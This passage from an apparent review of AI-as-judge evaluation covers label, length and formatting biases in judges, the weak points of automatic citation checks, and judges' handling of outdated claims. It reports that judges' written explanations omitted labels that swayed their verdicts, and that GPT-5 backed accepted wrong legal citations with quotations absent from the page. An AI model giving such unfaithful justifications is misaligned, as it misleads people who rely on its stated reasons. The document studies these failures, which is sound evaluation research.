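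### Labels for date and author

A label on a text can also influence a judge. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) took 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They told the judge that one text in each pair dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the labels and asked again.

On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of the 100 pairs when that answer was labeled 2025, and in 42 when it was labeled 1950. This is a 30-point shift, but more than 30 verdicts may have changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted by 16 points. On the stories, GPT-4o shifted by 16 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 4.

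Author labels had a similar effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 18 points more often when that answer was labelled as a human expert's and the other as from an unknown source than when the labels were swapped. Both judges also favoured texts labelled as written by a human over texts labelled as written by a language model. This preference was strongest for stories, at 16 points for GPT-4o and 22 for Gemini. On factual questions it was only 4 to 6 points, which could be chance with 100 pairs.

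The judges had to explain each verdict, and none of the explanations mentioned the labels. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead. A larger study by some of the same researchers, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges and found that two of them often did mention the date. On factual questions, Gemma 3 mentioned it in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 in 57%. Their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning the date did not remove its influence. On stories, the explanations almost never mentioned it.

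Labels that had no clear effect on the verdicts also appeared in the same two judges' explanations. When the label gave the author's ethnicity, it came up in 25% of Gemma's explanations and 46% of Qwen3's, but their verdicts on factual questions shifted by 0 and 3 points, respectively. A judge's explanation is therefore weak evidence of what influenced its verdict. Someone relying on the explanations would miss most of the date's influence and infer an influence of ethnicity that the verdicts don't show.

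Preferring the newer text is sometimes reasonable. If a judge cannot check a factual answer, a date of 1950 is some reason to suspect that the answer is out of date. This reason is weaker when the judge can see both answers in full, and it hardly applies to short stories, where Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points.

The judges in both studies are now old. Lukassen and colleagues did not test dates, but they added a sentence saying that 60–90% of people preferred the worse answer. This changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the five judges from 2026, and 15 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, after subtracting the changes seen when the team sent the same prompt twice. Attributing the worse answer to a famous model also had little effect on the newer judges, but invented references still had a considerable effect.

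*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) inserted opinions about the right verdict into the input of judges that work as agents, and reports that the opinions' effect grew steadily as the wording went from "might" to "definitely". An opinion credited to a domain expert had more influence than one credited to another language model. A note that named a source without giving an opinion had no more effect than filler of the same length. On four of the five datasets, the opinions more easily led the judges to reject correct work than to approve flawed work. These opinions concerned the verdict itself, so the results are only indirect evidence about confident claims inside a report.

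### Whether judges prefer longer text

Some older language-model judges favoured long answers, as researchers often say, and some judges still in use do too. Several of the newest give padded answers lower scores.

The strongest evidence against a preference for length seems to come from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), an audit of 21 judges covering about 541,000 judgments. For each judge, the team calculated the correlation between the difference in length between two answers and the verdict, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Every judge's correlation was below 0.011. However, this result comes from one run per judge on a single benchmark, MT-Bench, which consists of pairs of chatbot answers that people have compared.

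In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges, all of which also appear in the audit, and got a very different result. The test used 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and a fair judge should have called a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

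| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the expanded answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

Since the models are the same, the difference must come largely from the tests. In MT-Bench, the two answers differ in accuracy and style, among other things, and these differences can hide the effect of length. Soumik's pairs have roughly the same content, so even a slight preference can decide the verdict. The audit also used a fixed prompt and switched off or restricted built-in reasoning in most models that had it. Norman and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that the bias has gone.

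Soumik's sample is small, but other experiments also found that padding can have a strong effect. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that some judges of text and images strongly favour the wordier of two answers with the same meaning. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added fixed, harmless padding and measured a bias of 0.547 in a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 in the much stronger MiniMax models.

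Formatting mattered more than length in Soumik's experiment. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while the four judges chose it 73–97% of the time. Chen and colleagues' judges changed their verdict after only 3% of formatting edits, but they were grading single sentences for overclaiming, where formatting is less relevant.

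The newest judges often penalize padding instead of rewarding it. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers with redundant phrases, the five judges from 2026 changed 10 to 19 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, mostly against the padded answer. When the worse answer was padded instead, the same judges changed only 0 to 3, because they had already rejected that answer and a further penalty could not change the verdict. Many tests of length bias pad only the worse answer, so they would wrongly suggest that length doesn't affect these judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the older pattern and chose padded answers more often.

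The judges were told to ignore length, so this counts as a failure to follow the prompt. It is less clear that the verdicts were wrong, because the answers were equally correct and differed mainly in clarity, which padding reduces. The effect of tone is also hard to interpret. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered its share of the newer judges' verdicts by 55 to 77 points, the largest style effect in the study, but an angry answer may also be harder to follow.

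Padding can also change the meaning. Chen and colleagues' editing model kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim that is not in the evidence. In the first batch, annotators thought 67% of the padded pairs differed in how much they claimed. After the team blocked such phrases with a fixed list, the figure fell to 11%, but one annotator in three still thought that extra detail about a term changes the claim. Experiments that use a model to write neutral padding without a similar check may be measuring a reaction to the added claims.

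### Test sets that surface form can solve

Another explanation for the conflicting results, from Chen and colleagues, is that the test sets are at fault. They trained simple programs to predict the preferred answer in a pair from surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters. The programs had no access to the evidence and could not assess whether a claim was true. They still picked the preferred answer 55–67% of the time on four public test sets, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure, 67.4%, was for the human votes in MT-Bench.

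RewardBench, a widely used test of models that score answers, was designed so that the preferred answers were not longer than the rejected ones and a bias towards long answers would not help. As a result, choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs. A judge that has learned to prefer short answers would therefore score above chance without assessing their content.

A test set can hide a judge's preference for length if the shorter answer is better in most pairs. Suppose the shorter answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs. A judge chooses correctly in 48 of those 60, and in 38 of the 40 pairs where the longer answer is better. It favours length, because it errs more often when the shorter answer is better. Yet it chooses the longer answer in 38 + 12 = 50 pairs, so counting how often it chooses the longer answer shows no preference.

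An accurate judge can look biased toward length if longer answers are usually better, because it will choose them more often. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.7 between the length of AI research agents' answers and their accuracy. This probably reflects the agents' ability rather than length itself, since GPT-5.5 came second with one of the shortest answers, at about 990 words. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) compared six datasets and found that judges were less accurate on longer texts in some but not in others.

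Reward models, which supply the training signal, differ in a way that fits this account. In a test on school mathematics problems, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was long and 50% when it was short. All four newer models did better when the correct solution was short. Developers could have encouraged this reversal by selecting models for their RewardBench scores, but the experiment does not test that.

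Surface clues do not fully explain the results of the 21-judge audit. Its judges agreed with the human votes in MT-Bench on 79–85% of the pairs that people had not called a tie, and surface features alone predict two thirds of the votes. If length is an important one of those features, judges that agree with the votes should also show some correlation with length. The reported correlation, below 0.011 for every judge, is therefore surprisingly low and worth recalculating from the individual verdicts, which Norman and colleagues plan to release. Until then, experiments that change the length of only one answer in a pair are better evidence about a judge's preferences, provided that they pad the better answer in some trials and the worse answer in others.

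Better test sets can reduce the problem. RM-Bench includes each pair of answers at three levels of style and mixes the levels, so that the more elaborate answer is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Chen and colleagues' programs did worst on this set, at 54.7%.

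## Citation checks and what they miss

An automatic citation check gives the judge the pages a report cites as well as the report's text. Most such checks work in four steps, like FACT, the citation score of DeepResearch Bench, and errors can get through at every step. They extract each claim with its link, fetch the page, judge whether it supports the claim, and average the verdicts.

### Extracting claims and fetching pages

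A claim without a link never reaches the judge. Suppose a report makes 100 claims, cites a source for only 10 of them, and all 10 sources support it. Its citation accuracy is 100%, although nobody has checked the other 90 claims. Ben Avraham and colleagues guard against this with a score that combines CA, the share of checkable claims that have a citation, with CF, the share of cited claims that their sources support:

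citation integrity = 2 × CA × CF / (CA + CF)

The report in the example gets 2 × 0.1 × 1 / 1.1 = 0.18. Three open-source research agents scored 1, 5 and 16 out of 100 on this measure. The agent that scored 5 had the highest factuality score of the three, so a report can cite almost nothing and still be more accurate than others. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which tests how well agents revise their reports, separates the two problems by giving one score for cited claims and another for all claims.

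The extraction step can also skip cited claims. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces citation mistakes to the parts of a research agent that caused them, does not extract numbers in tables, even when a citation follows them.

The judge does not always read the whole page. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, a small model first summarises each page to save money, so the judge may reject a sound claim because the summary left out the relevant sentence. Cutting each source off after a fixed length has a similar effect. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn that this truncation makes unsupported citations look several times as common as they are.

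Dead links lower the score under some formulas but not others. *InsightRAG* (2026), which introduces a system for writing scientific surveys, counts a reference it cannot check as unsupported, while Ben Avraham and colleagues leave such references out. If a report has 80 supported claims, 10 unsupported ones and 10 with dead links, it scores 80% by the first method and 89% by the second.

### When the cited page is wrong

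Even when every step works, the check only establishes that the report agrees with its sources. Suppose a report from December 2026 makes ten claims about the Eskmouth bridge, and each cited page contains exactly what the report takes from it:

| Claim | Cited page | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1962 | Newspaper with a misprint | No, 1926 |
| The toll is £2 | Council page from 2021 | No, £3.50 |
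| The bridge is 410 metres long | Tourist guide | No, 310 metres |
| It was the county's first toll bridge | Local history blog | No, the second |
| Traffic is a fifth lower than in 2019 | Traffic survey | Yes |
| A factory on the far bank closed in 2020 | Newspaper | Yes |
| The council owns the bridge | Council page | Yes |
| Motorcycles cross free | Council page | Yes |
| The bridge closes in high winds | Travel bulletin | Yes |
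| A railway crosses the river nearby | Map | Yes |

The report scores 100% on citation support and 60% on truth. Correcting an error can lower the citation support score. If the agent changed the toll to £3.50 but still linked to the old council page, truth would rise to 70% and citation support would fall to 90%.

Goo and colleagues compared whether claims were supported with whether they were true on PubMedQA, a set of questions about the conclusions of medical studies. Their citation judge's verdicts agreed with the correct answers hardly more than chance would predict (kappa of 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The team expected this, because the judge checked whether a passage supported a claim, not whether the conclusion was right.

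The agent being tested also chooses which pages to cite. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a study of small research agents, notes that an agent can therefore cite the wrong sources and still score well on support. The study corrects for this by multiplying the share of supported claims by the share of expected sources that the agent cited. An agent that supported 95% of its claims but cited only two of five expected sources would score 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. This method requires a list of expected sources, which rarely exists for an open research question.

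Ben Avraham and colleagues ran an experiment on well-cited falsehoods, using 15 hand-written pairs of claims. Each pair has a true claim with a sound source and a false claim with a page that supports it. One false claim, citing a 2019 study, is that about 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity. The true claim paired with it is that the illicit share of cryptocurrency transactions is below 1%. Other false claims are that engine oil needs changing every 3,000 miles and that the Earth is a stationary plane.

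The researchers began with 15 true claims and replaced a growing share of them with their false counterparts, until all 15 were false. FACT's score stayed at about 100% throughout. The score from the team's own factuality check, which searches the web for evidence for and against each claim, fell almost in a straight line as the false share rose.

FACT's scores stayed flat because of the experiment's design. The researchers chose pages that would pass a support check, and they skipped the extraction step by giving FACT the claims and links directly. Any judge that correctly checked whether the page supports the claim would have scored near 100% at every stage. The experiment therefore can't measure how many errors FACT misses in real reports, because that depends on how often agents cite pages like these.

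FACT's judge did not use its stored knowledge to overrule a source. It passed the claim that the Earth is a stationary plane, although any recent language model has learned that the Earth is round. Following the source is correct behaviour for a citation check, but it means that developers cannot rely on the judge to flag even well-known falsehoods.

The experiment also shows that misleading pages can appear on reputable websites. The claim that cracking knuckles can increase the risk of arthritis links to the US National Institutes of Health, so checking the cited site's reputation would probably not have helped.

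The drop in the factuality score is good evidence that searching outside sources can expose well-cited falsehoods. But these were mostly famous myths, which many other pages debunk, and an obscure error would be harder to expose. A few of the "false" claims are also debatable. One is only that widespread use of electric cars "may" increase emissions.

### Pages on the right subject that make a different point

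A cited page can also be accurate and relevant without supporting the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report that calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. In the paper's test report, which contains many planted errors, 98% of the links worked and 79% of the sources were relevant, but only 18% supported the claim. Checking that a link works, or that a cited paper exists, would miss nearly all of these faults.

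Lawyers face the same problem when a brief cites a real case for a claim that the case does not support. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. Each judge received a passage and the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page, and had to determine whether the source supported the passage.

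Verma changed the case in some citations and only the page number in others. The language-model judges caught 93–100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When the citation gave the right case but a page on a different point, they accepted 39–64% of the citations in court opinions and 17–49% of those in briefs. They may have been right to accept some of these, because a new page can support the passage by chance. Three legal analysts who checked a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84–88% of the time.

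In one example, a court opinion quotes the phrase "statements must be analyzed in context" from a case about an Atlantic City casino. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, where the court in that case discusses competition between casinos. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation and justified its verdict with a quotation that is not on the page. It invented a similar justification for about two thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, so its explanations would falsely reassure a lawyer who relied on them.

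An ordinary text search could catch many of these errors without a language model. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a passage that contained a direct quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt, telling the judge to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right subject. The table gives results for court opinions, in percent.

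| Judge | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Valid citations flagged, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 34.9 | 77.5 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8 | 13.1 | 73.2 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2 | 11.9 | 77.9 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 51.5 | 5.1 |

Verma's conclusion that the stricter prompt makes judges more sceptical of all citations, but no more selective, seems too pessimistic. In 13 of the 14 configurations (all but Gemini 2.5 Flash), the share of wrong pages that judges caught rose by more percentage points than the share of valid citations they flagged, so balanced accuracy improved. With the stricter prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 15 points more of the wrong pages and flagged only one point more of the valid citations.

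A cited page can also make nearly the same point as the report, but more cautiously. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 198 passages with two claims, one that the passage justifies and one that goes slightly too far. In one passage, each Ebola patient typically infects 1.5 to 2.0 people, while the stronger claim gives the number as 2.0. Another passage reports a trial in children, and the stronger claim leaves out that the patients were children.

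Four judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each claim as fully supported, partially supported or unsupported. In 47% of cases, they failed to grade a justified claim above an exaggerated one. When the prompt asked whether the evidence was strong enough for the wording, the failure rate fell to 24.5%. Listing the kinds of exaggeration to look for did not change the result, so the improvement seems to have come more from asking that question than from giving detailed guidance.

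A program that only counted the words shared by claim and passage failed 33% of the time, less often than the judges did with the ordinary prompt. This doesn't show that word counting is the better method, because a tie counted as a failure, and ties are much more likely with the judges' three grades than with the program's finer scale. The researchers also picked passages that are easy to exaggerate, so the failure rates don't show how often judges miss exaggeration in ordinary reports.

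Near misses like these can undermine a citation checker's guaranteed detection rate. Goo and colleagues set a cut-off so that their checker would flag 90% of unsupported citations. They chose it using passages that came from the right scientific paper but did not answer the question, and the checker gave these an average support score of 0.20. Claims that people had labelled as unsupported by an on-topic passage averaged 0.50, and the same cut-off caught only 37% of them. Choosing the cut-off on examples like the ones the checker will face restores the guarantee, but the checker then flags more sound citations.

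A source may contain the exact claim and still lack the authority to justify it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, points out that a blog post, a dissenting opinion and a statute in force cannot all justify the same legal claims. A dissent may state a rule explicitly, but it gives the view of judges who were outvoted.

### Partial support

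Many citations support only part of a claim. A cited page might confirm that a drug lowers blood pressure but not give the dose in the report. Designers of a scoring method have to decide how much credit such a citation gets. *InsightRAG* counts partial support as support, while Ben Avraham and colleagues give it half credit.

The choice can change which system looks best. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions from clinical guidelines and back each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Software confirmed that the quotations were genuine, and a judge decided how much of each claim they supported. The table shows the percentage of all claims that count as supported under each rule. The half-credit column is calculated from the other two.

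| Model | Partial support counts fully | Partial support counts half | Only full support counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 87.0 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.4 | 84.7 | 72.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.3 | 65.2 | 33.1 |

The four models are within about a point of each other under the most lenient rule, but Claude Opus 5 is 35 points behind DeepSeek V4 Pro under the strictest.

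Opus 5 scored low mainly because it quoted too little. When Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections that the model had read, they found quotations that fully supported 85% of its claims. A reader who wants to verify an answer from the quotations alone needs the strict score, but that score greatly overstates how often the model's claims lack support in the guidelines.

Partial support is also common when agents cite whole papers. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions, a judge found that 41% of DeepSeek-V4's citations to real papers supported the claim and another 46% supported part of it. The model's citation accuracy is therefore 41%, or 87% if partial support counts. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so some papers it marked as partial support may fully support the claim in their main text.

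### Disagreement among citation judges

Judges applying the same rule to the same citations can produce very different scores. Goo and colleagues had five automatic judges check answers that AI systems had written from scientific papers. The most lenient judge rated about 3% of citations as unsupported, while the strictest rated 14–18% as unsupported.

The team also ran the judges on 208 claim-passage pairs that people had labelled, to see which judges were right. Balanced accuracy, in the last column, can be calculated from the other two.

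| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| OpenScholar's judge | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.61 |

Collot and colleagues' formula implies that a true gap of 20 points between two agents would shrink to about 9 points when measured with AttrScore and 4 with DeBERTa. The judges differ mainly in how much evidence a claim needs to be accepted. The three that give numerical scores separate supported from unsupported claims about equally well.

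These error rates don't carry over to other texts. DeBERTa flagged fewer than a fifth of the citations in the AI systems' answers, but it would have flagged most of them if it had accepted only a quarter of the supported claims there. A developer therefore can't use a judge's error rates from one collection to correct its scores on another.

The judges also flagged different citations. Goo and colleagues compared three of them on 300 cited sentences, using a measure of agreement that considers only the flags:

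agreement on flags = 2 × (citations both judges flag) / (citations flagged by A + citations flagged by B)

Suppose two judges check 300 sentences and each flags 20 citations, 6 of them in common. Both accept 266 of the sentences, or 89%, but their agreement on flags, which is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags, is 12 / 40 = 0.30. Each judge accepts 14 of the 20 citations that the other rejects. The real judges scored between 0.27 and 0.30 on this measure, so two editors using different judges to find bad citations would get largely different lists.

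Leung and colleagues found less disagreement among larger models. Six models judged whether the citation supported the claim in 624 pairs, and they were unanimous on all but 115. A person settled those 115, and no model matched the person's verdict on more than 67% of them. When the team tested eight judges on all 624 pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for judging support, but its lead was within the margin of error, even over a model that costs about a fiftieth as much.

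A judge's complaints can be much less reliable than its approvals. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether research results supported the claims made about them, and two PhD students checked a sample. Both students agreed with the judge on 9 of the 12 claims it had called supported, but they never both agreed with it on the 12 it had called overstated or contradicted. The researchers therefore stopped relying on that distinction.

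Other checks of citation judges are more encouraging. FACT's judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.94 against human labels, and *Who is the Agent to Blame?* reports substantial agreement between its automatic verdicts and human ones. The results probably differ because many ordinary citations either clearly support a claim or clearly don't, while Verma, Leung and colleagues, and others deliberately built cases where the source almost supports the claim.

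Two judges may disagree about how many citations are bad but still agree on which system is worst. The two judges in *OpenBioRQ* found that 15.9% and 10.6% of real citations did not support the claim at all, but both ranked the same three models in the same order. Rankings based on citation scores are therefore more reliable than the scores themselves, at least when the same judge grades every system and the gaps are large.

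### References as a sign of quality

A judge that never opens the sources can still react to the presence of references. Ye, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), using models that are now obsolete. They had a language model invent a plausible book reference, with an author and page number, and added it to one of two competing answers. ChatGPT kept its original verdict in 66% of cases, compared with 91% when the researchers only repeated the question. The figures were 79% and 93% for GPT-4o, while GPT-4-Turbo was barely affected, at 85% and 86%.

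Invented books and quotations influenced the judges more than invented web addresses did. The judges sometimes gave the reference as a reason for their choice, so their explanations revealed its influence more than they revealed the influence of dates. Ye and colleagues therefore had some success when they asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 to look for signs of bias in the material. Both models identified the influence of a reference in 84% of cases. RACE, the quality score of DeepResearch Bench, avoids the problem because its judge never sees the citations.

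*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) introduces AuthorityBench, which covers newer models. The benchmark tests how models answer questions, not how judges grade reports, so its results apply to judges only indirectly. The researchers gave seven models true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, with a real citation, an invented one or none. Another model, given the correct answers, marked the responses.

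An invented citation on a true claim raised the error rate in all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points. In GPT-5.4 mini, the rate rose from 18% to 37%. Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven. Whether an invented article was in an obscure journal or in *Nature* made no consistent difference. The wording of the citation mattered more. Citations that opened the sentence, as in "According to...", tended to raise the error rate the most, and those with only a name and year tended to raise it the least.

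Not all the models fit Khurana and colleagues' interpretation of these results as deference to authority. A model that deferred to citations should have accepted more true claims. Llama 3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini instead made more mistakes on true claims, while invented citations reduced their errors on false claims by 7 to 14 points. They would behave this way if a citation made them more likely to reject any claim. Two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more mistakes on both true and false claims.

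AuthorityBench therefore doesn't show that references raise the scores current judges give. Lukassen and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Invented references still noticeably swayed their five judges from 2026 when the judges compared two answers.

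## Claims that were once true and no longer are

A source can also go out of date before somebody cites it, as the council's page on the Eskmouth toll did. To check whether a claim is current, a judge needs the date the question is about, the period in which the claim was true, and whatever replaced it.

Suppose the council raised the toll from £2 to £3.50 on 1 March 2025. A claim that was true from date a until date b is current at date D if:

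a ≤ D < b

For the £2 toll, b is 1 March 2025. The claim is stale for a question about December 2026 but correct for a question about what drivers paid in 2022. A judge that rejected every old figure would get the second question wrong. A newer document also doesn't always replace an older one. For example, if the council exempts ambulances in 2026, everyone else still pays £3.50.

Reports often leave out one of these dates. One task in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, allows only research and data from before May 2024. The judge, GPT-5.5, flagged that one report cited a publication without giving the month, and scored the report 4 for keeping to the cutoff. An outside check then found that the publication was too recent, and the score fell to 3.

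### Two opposite mistakes

A judge that relies on stored knowledge can pass a stale claim because it matches what the model learned, or reject a true one because the fact changed after training. A judge whose training ended in 2024 and included the £2 toll at Eskmouth would probably approve the outdated report and mark the correct one wrong. Its balanced accuracy would then be 0, lower than that of a judge that knew nothing about Eskmouth and guessed.

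Ordinary news can cause the second mistake. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) gives an example from Myanmar, where the junta ended the country's state of emergency on 31 July 2025. The event was too recent to be in the stored knowledge of six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which many experiments use as a judge. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that models were much worse at checking claims from after their training, although the newer claims may also have been harder in other ways.

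Developers could try to avoid the problem by using a judge only on questions older than its training cutoff, but that date is hard to establish. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that some models give a cutoff that is too early and also invent events from long after their training ended. Several have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because developers add knowledge at different stages of training.

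An answer key reduces the need for stored knowledge, but keys also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2023 key that lists China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India is marked wrong. The researchers took the time-sensitive questions from five popular test sets and looked up the current answers in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the keys no longer matched. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17–24% of these questions, depending on the test set.

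The 64% figure for BoolQ is hard to believe. BoolQ's questions are yes-or-no, so even random answers would disagree with the key only about half the time. The figure probably reflects a fault in the lookup or the matching as well as real change. The figures for the other four sets, which range from 24% to 37%, will also include some errors, because people who checked the lookup found it accurate about 90% of the time.

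A judge could sometimes correct an outdated reference answer from its own knowledge. But in Lee and colleagues' experiment, judges overruled reference answers less often on fast-changing facts, where those answers go out of date soonest.

### Reports from three different dates

Ben Avraham and colleagues tested whether RACE, the quality score of DeepResearch Bench, falls when a report is out of date. They chose 20 questions with fast-changing answers, on subjects such as the war in Sudan and the legal status of TikTok in the US. An open-source research agent wrote three reports for each question. One used information up to December 2025, and the other two had cutoffs of 1 January 2025 and 1 January 2024. The researchers enforced the cutoffs by stating them in the agent's instructions and removing later pages from its search results.

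The researchers scored every report with RACE and with their own measure, Key-Information Coverage, which is the share of checklist items that a report covers. An agent writes the checklist after searching the web for current facts.

| Average score | December 2025 | January 2025 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, comprehensiveness | 50.02 | 50.04 | 44.81 |
| RACE, insight | 50.54 | 48.78 | 41.68 |
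| Checklist from current sources | 79.35 | 44.80 | 22.34 |

Reports that were almost a year out of date got the same RACE score for comprehensiveness as current ones, but their checklist score was 35 points lower.

The TikTok question, for example, was about how close ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was to the deadline for selling TikTok's US operations. One RACE criterion is whether the report gives the exact initial deadline and explains any possible extensions. A report with information only up to January 2025 can meet that criterion by giving the original date, 19 January 2025. By December 2025, the deadline had moved to 23 January 2026. The checklist requires the new date and the deal that ByteDance signed in mid-December to create a US joint venture.

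When the TikTok report was a year older, its RACE scores rose from 48.61 to 51.67 for comprehensiveness and from 53.70 to 60.86 for insight, but its checklist score fell from 95.83 to 50. RACE's criteria describe the kind of fact a report should contain, so an outdated fact of the right kind satisfies them. The judge writes the criteria without searching, so it could not have included a deal signed after its training.

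RACE did give lower scores when an old report contained little information. On the powers and funding of DOGE, the US cost-cutting office set up in January 2025, the comprehensiveness score fell from 54 to 40 and then 24. A judge can detect missing information from the text of a report, but not a superseded deadline, which looks like any other date.

The averages make RACE look slightly less sensitive to age than it was. For the January 2025 reports, comprehensiveness rose on 10 of the 20 questions and fell on the other 10, but the mean stayed about the same because the score for the question on the US Strategic Bitcoin Reserve rose from 48 to 79. Without that question, the mean falls from 50.1 to 48.5. The January 2024 average has a different problem, because it includes a report on Sudan that scored 0 on all three measures, which looks like a failed run.

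In the Bitcoin result, the judge may have rejected something because it was newer than its training. Under RACE's formula, a score of 79 means the old report's marks were nearly four times the reference's. Since marks stop at 10, the reference averaged at most 2.6. If the reference was up to date, the judge may have thought the reserve, which the US created in March 2025, was made up. A defective reference would have the same effect, and we can't tell from the published scores which explanation is right. The question on the current pope shows a similar pattern. Leo XIV succeeded Francis in May 2025, yet the current report scored 48 for comprehensiveness, while the older ones scored 54 and 56 despite both scoring 0 on the checklist.

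The experiment nearly guaranteed the drop in the checklist score, so the drop is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers built the checklist from recent facts and then withheld those facts from the agent when it wrote the older reports. The result shows that the checklist works when a whole report is out of date, but most stale claims probably appear in reports that are otherwise current. A report could also give the new TikTok deadline in one place and the old one in another and still pass, because the checklist only checks whether the right date appears. The checklist itself also goes out of date quickly. One item requires the report to convey that about 31 days remain until the deadline, which was true only in late December 2025.

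The finding about RACE is the more reliable of the two because it does not depend on the quality of the checklist. It is still based on 20 questions, chosen because their answers change fast, and one report per version. The cutoffs were also simulated. The model behind the agent kept everything it had learned in training, so the older reports may contain newer facts and be less stale than intended.

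### Replaced internet standards

Everything in the dated reports aged at once, whereas *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel) tested a single outdated citation at a time. It used Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that set out how the internet works. The publisher's index records which RFC replaced which, so annotators did not have to decide which citations were out of date.

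They drew 48 replacements from the index. In one of them, RFC 6312, on mobile networks, came out in July 2011, and RFC 6342 replaced it a month later under the same title. For each replacement, the researchers wrote one wrong answer and three right ones to the question of which document specifies a given subject on a given date:

| Document cited | Date in the question | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
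| RFC 6312 | October 2026 | Outdated |
| RFC 6342 | October 2026 | Correct |
| RFC 6312 | Before RFC 6342 came out | Correct |
| An older RFC from another pair, which a newer one updates but does not replace | After the update | Correct |

The third answer cites the same document as the first, so a judge that flags old documents regardless of the date will misjudge one of the two answers. The fourth answer is a decoy meant to catch judges that flag any document when a newer one exists on the same subject.

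The judge saw the question, the answer, and the title, date and abstract of both documents. The researchers removed any sentence in the abstracts that announced the replacement. They counted an outdated citation as caught only if the judge gave replacement as the reason. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 26B each objected to between 19 and 22 of the 48 answers that cited the current document, but never on the grounds that it had been replaced. Without the rule, these judges would seem to reject two in five current citations as outdated.

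Given only the texts, GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the 48 outdated citations, Gemini 43, Claude 37 and Gemma 31. They almost never objected to an old document that was right for its date. An older model in the pilot study, Qwen 2.5 32B, shows why the test also needs citations that were correct on their date. It caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations but also rejected 43 of the 48 correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.49, no better than chance. With two worked examples added to the prompt, it rejected only 5 of the correct ones.

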